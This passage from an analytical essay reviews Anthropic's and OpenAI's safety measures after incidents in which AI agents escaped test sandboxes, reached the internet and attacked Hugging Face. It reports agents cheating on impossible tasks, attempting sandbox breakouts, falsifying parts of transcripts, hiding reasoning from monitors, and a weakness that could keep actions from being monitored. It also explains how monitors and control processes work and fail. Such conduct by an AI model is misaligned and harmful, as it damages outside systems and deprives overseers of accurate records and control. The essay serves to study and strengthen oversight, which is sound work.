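This suggests that taking out broken tasks would have removed much of the pressure to cheat, though it doesn't prove that impossible tasks caused the attack, since very hard tasks also lead agents to work for longer. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm, before they start, that each challenge is solvable in principle. OpenAI is training its models to report broken tasks or stop safely. In dependability terms, Anthropic's check prevents a fault and OpenAI's training helps the model tolerate one. Both seem necessary because, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, it is difficult to ensure that every task in a large training run can be solved as intended.

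Anthropic also tested the effect of bad training tasks by deliberately training a large model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several public Claude models misbehaved to the same degree.

Comparing the model with its earlier version isolates the effect of the training. But that training used 80 flawed environments in a row, whereas in the spring Anthropic had flagged problems in just over 10% of the environments it was using. Anthropic had also found human reviewers dismissing some correct warnings as false alarms, so the quality of task checks depends on the people who settle doubtful cases.

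Monitoring ranks lower because it detects an action but leaves someone else to stop it. Anthropic and OpenAI use similar words for measures that differ in this respect. Anthropic's new classifier blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, so it belongs with the output classifier on the shop's table. OpenAI's monitoring belongs with live monitoring because it alerts staff, who should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says it eventually wants to automate shutdown for severe cases.

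### Measures that depend on one another

Ten listed measures may not provide ten independent barriers. Anthropic acknowledged that before July it relied largely on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. OpenAI's technical report similarly calls for several independent controls for each security objective. It is harder to establish that the new controls are independent than that they exist.

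Monitoring depends partly on how the developer trains the model. OpenAI's monitors examine a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, so they work better when the model writes down what it intends. Anthropic tries not to reward or penalise that reasoning during training, because a model could learn to hide what it is really thinking, but it found that a fraction of its training runs had done so accidentally. Such a mistake could weaken a monitor months later. OpenAI's September guidelines address this by hiding the reasoning from automated scorers, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

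Monitors and investigators also need accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI's technical report says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors ultimately use, so the two findings may concern different records. OpenAI has since recommended storing transcripts so that nobody can alter them.

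Using models to guard other models creates another shared dependency. OpenAI uses its own models to attack its sandboxes and to review its agents' activity, and expects models to do most security work soon. Models from one company may miss the same problems, as the AI judges in Yang's study did. If an agent and its reviewer both fail to detect that an action is out of bounds, a stronger sandbox may be the only thing that can stop it.

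There is some evidence about whether containment and monitoring fail together. OpenAI says its tests before training resumed found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from monitors, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. This doesn't rule out a route that is difficult to exploit. In a separate review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published in October.

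Measures that don't reduce risk directly depend on all the others. Moving staff to security reduces risk when they finish a better sandbox, and a safety case reduces risk when its reviewers can stop a run that fails it. An organisation that counts either measure as a separate layer of protection would count the same safeguard twice.

### Levels of control that the measures leave alone

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents. A control-structure diagram helps explain why, because it includes the people at the levels above the sandbox, and much of what went wrong at OpenAI happened among them.

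An internal team noticed in late May that agents were communicating and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand the significance of this activity, and the tests resumed. The company had the information more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face. It had not reached the people who could have used it, and no barrier between the agents and the internet would fix that problem.

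OpenAI's new response plan does address it by setting clearer rules for when staff must escalate a concern, which teams respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. Carlucci and colleagues found that none of the public frameworks and laws they studied named a person with the power to narrow internal use, so naming someone would fill a gap. How well this works will depend on whether that person is free to stop an expensive run for what may be a false alarm.

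Less has changed in company governance. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. According to OpenAI's technical report, the remedies went through these processes. None of the plan's four areas changes the processes, though OpenAI intends to revise the framework.

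Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, calls the incident the most significant test so far of the committee's powers. Those powers are supposed to include halting a model's release, but that would not have prevented this harm because OpenAI never planned to release the model mainly responsible.

The measures give people outside the companies some feedback but no new commands. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood over a thousand transcripts and let them work on site for six days, but it set the dates they could investigate and could remove confidential information from their report. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR also wants companies to track such incidents systematically, and outside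 experts with access to the models and training data to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. METR had already documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers.

Neither company's August statement gives an outsider the power to stop a training run. Both companies can slow down when they judge it necessary, and both did, but a company that pauses alone may fall behind its competitors, and better sandboxes don't reduce that pressure. Anthropic says a coordinated, industry-wide slowdown would need government as well as companies, and that it would welcome a mechanism others could verify.

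### What "pre-deployment" concealed

A model can cause harm before it is deployed, though people tend to take "pre-deployment" to mean "not yet able to hurt anyone". At OpenAI, the model mainly responsible was only for internal research, so a safeguard scheduled for deployment would never have reached it. The *Preparedness Framework* had a similar limitation because it required safeguards during development only at Critical, the stricter of its two thresholds.

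The label also hid how little protection the models had. OpenAI ran the tests without the safeguards in its customer version because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. Its monitors already covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these tests. OpenAI later found that using the customer version's standing instructions and surrounding software, which it had assigned to the deployment stage, could make the models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same kind of test. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* adds that a model in development may not yet have finished its safety training.

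Anthropic's security work in the spring had a related gap. It covered training and internal use but missed evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. Anthropic gives outside testers versions of its models with weaker safeguards so that they can measure dangerous skills accurately. A model may therefore have fewer protections during a test than it will have when customers use it, and the test may run on computers that the developer doesn't control.

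Adversarial testing is awkward to list as an intervention because it can itself be hazardous. A test of a model's hacking skills, for example, can be dangerous if the model has a connection to real systems. Most of the practices that Anthropic now asks of outside testers are safeguards for the test itself. They include blocking internet access by default, verifying the block before every test, and monitoring the agent while it works.

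Testers should also phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, testers had told the models they had no internet access when they did. Anthropic thinks this may have made it harder for the models to recognise that the systems they found were real. In control-loop terms, a false claim gives the agent a wrong picture of what it controls, while an instruction still applies even if the tester has made a mistake.

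OpenAI's November statement replaces the single boundary at release with three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move from one to the next. Internal use therefore has a name and some entry requirements, which it lacks under a single boundary. This addresses a real problem, because an internal model had already taken unwanted actions in staff sessions before the summer's changes. OpenAI put that model back into use with a monitor that can pause a session, although the user may choose to continue. A test of an unreleased model at another organisation doesn't fit neatly into any of the three stages.

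Requiring a safety case for training moves the boundary earlier in the lifecycle. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a safety case supports a decision to deploy a system, whereas OpenAI's September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. A developer that followed only those guidelines would have a documented argument for training a model but would still need another for letting its staff use it.

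### A record for any intervention

A short record can hold the facts that the labels leave out. It needs eight fields, filled in here for OpenAI's monitoring of agents during training and tests:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard addressed | An agent in training or testing that can reach systems outside its task |
| Date of effect | When someone stops the run; OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of spotting a problem and gives them 30 more to rule out a false alarm |
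| Part changed | The system around the model |
| Mechanism | Detectors examine the model's internal activity, AI reviewers investigate doubtful cases, and serious ones go to staff |
| Position | After an agent steps out of bounds and, if the response is quick, before it harms anyone outside; feedback in the control loop |
| What it depends on | Informative reasoning, complete records, reviewers without the agent's blind spots, and staff who can stop a run |
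| Who can remove it | OpenAI, which runs it; an agent may also find a way round it |
| Evidence that it works | One replayed incident and one live alert, both reported by OpenAI |

The evidence field is the most worth debating. OpenAI replayed its records of the July incident through the new monitoring. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring would have alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Even if staff had used their full 30 minutes to decide, they would have had more than a day left before the breach.

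But OpenAI had studied this incident closely and used what it learned to make its monitors better at spotting the same kind of behaviour. Replaying the incident therefore tests the monitors, to some extent, on a failure they had already been improved to catch.

The September alert is stronger evidence because nobody knew the incident was coming. The monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, while the run was still under way. But one success is not enough to estimate a detection rate, and neither result shows how many false alarms staff handle. The weakness that METR and Redwood found earlier in the year belongs in the same field, with a note that outsiders had not checked the repair.

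An organisation choosing between measures would want to add a field for cost. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers, which may explain why developers are tempted to leave some activity unmonitored.

The record also needs a date and a statement of coverage. On 18 August, OpenAI required this monitoring for training and tests with tools on models at or above a certain capability, and for every use of its Astra models with tools. By November, it covered all internal deployments with tools. Before July, OpenAI could have truthfully said "we monitor our agents' reasoning" about much of its work without giving a reader any information about the tests in which the harm began.
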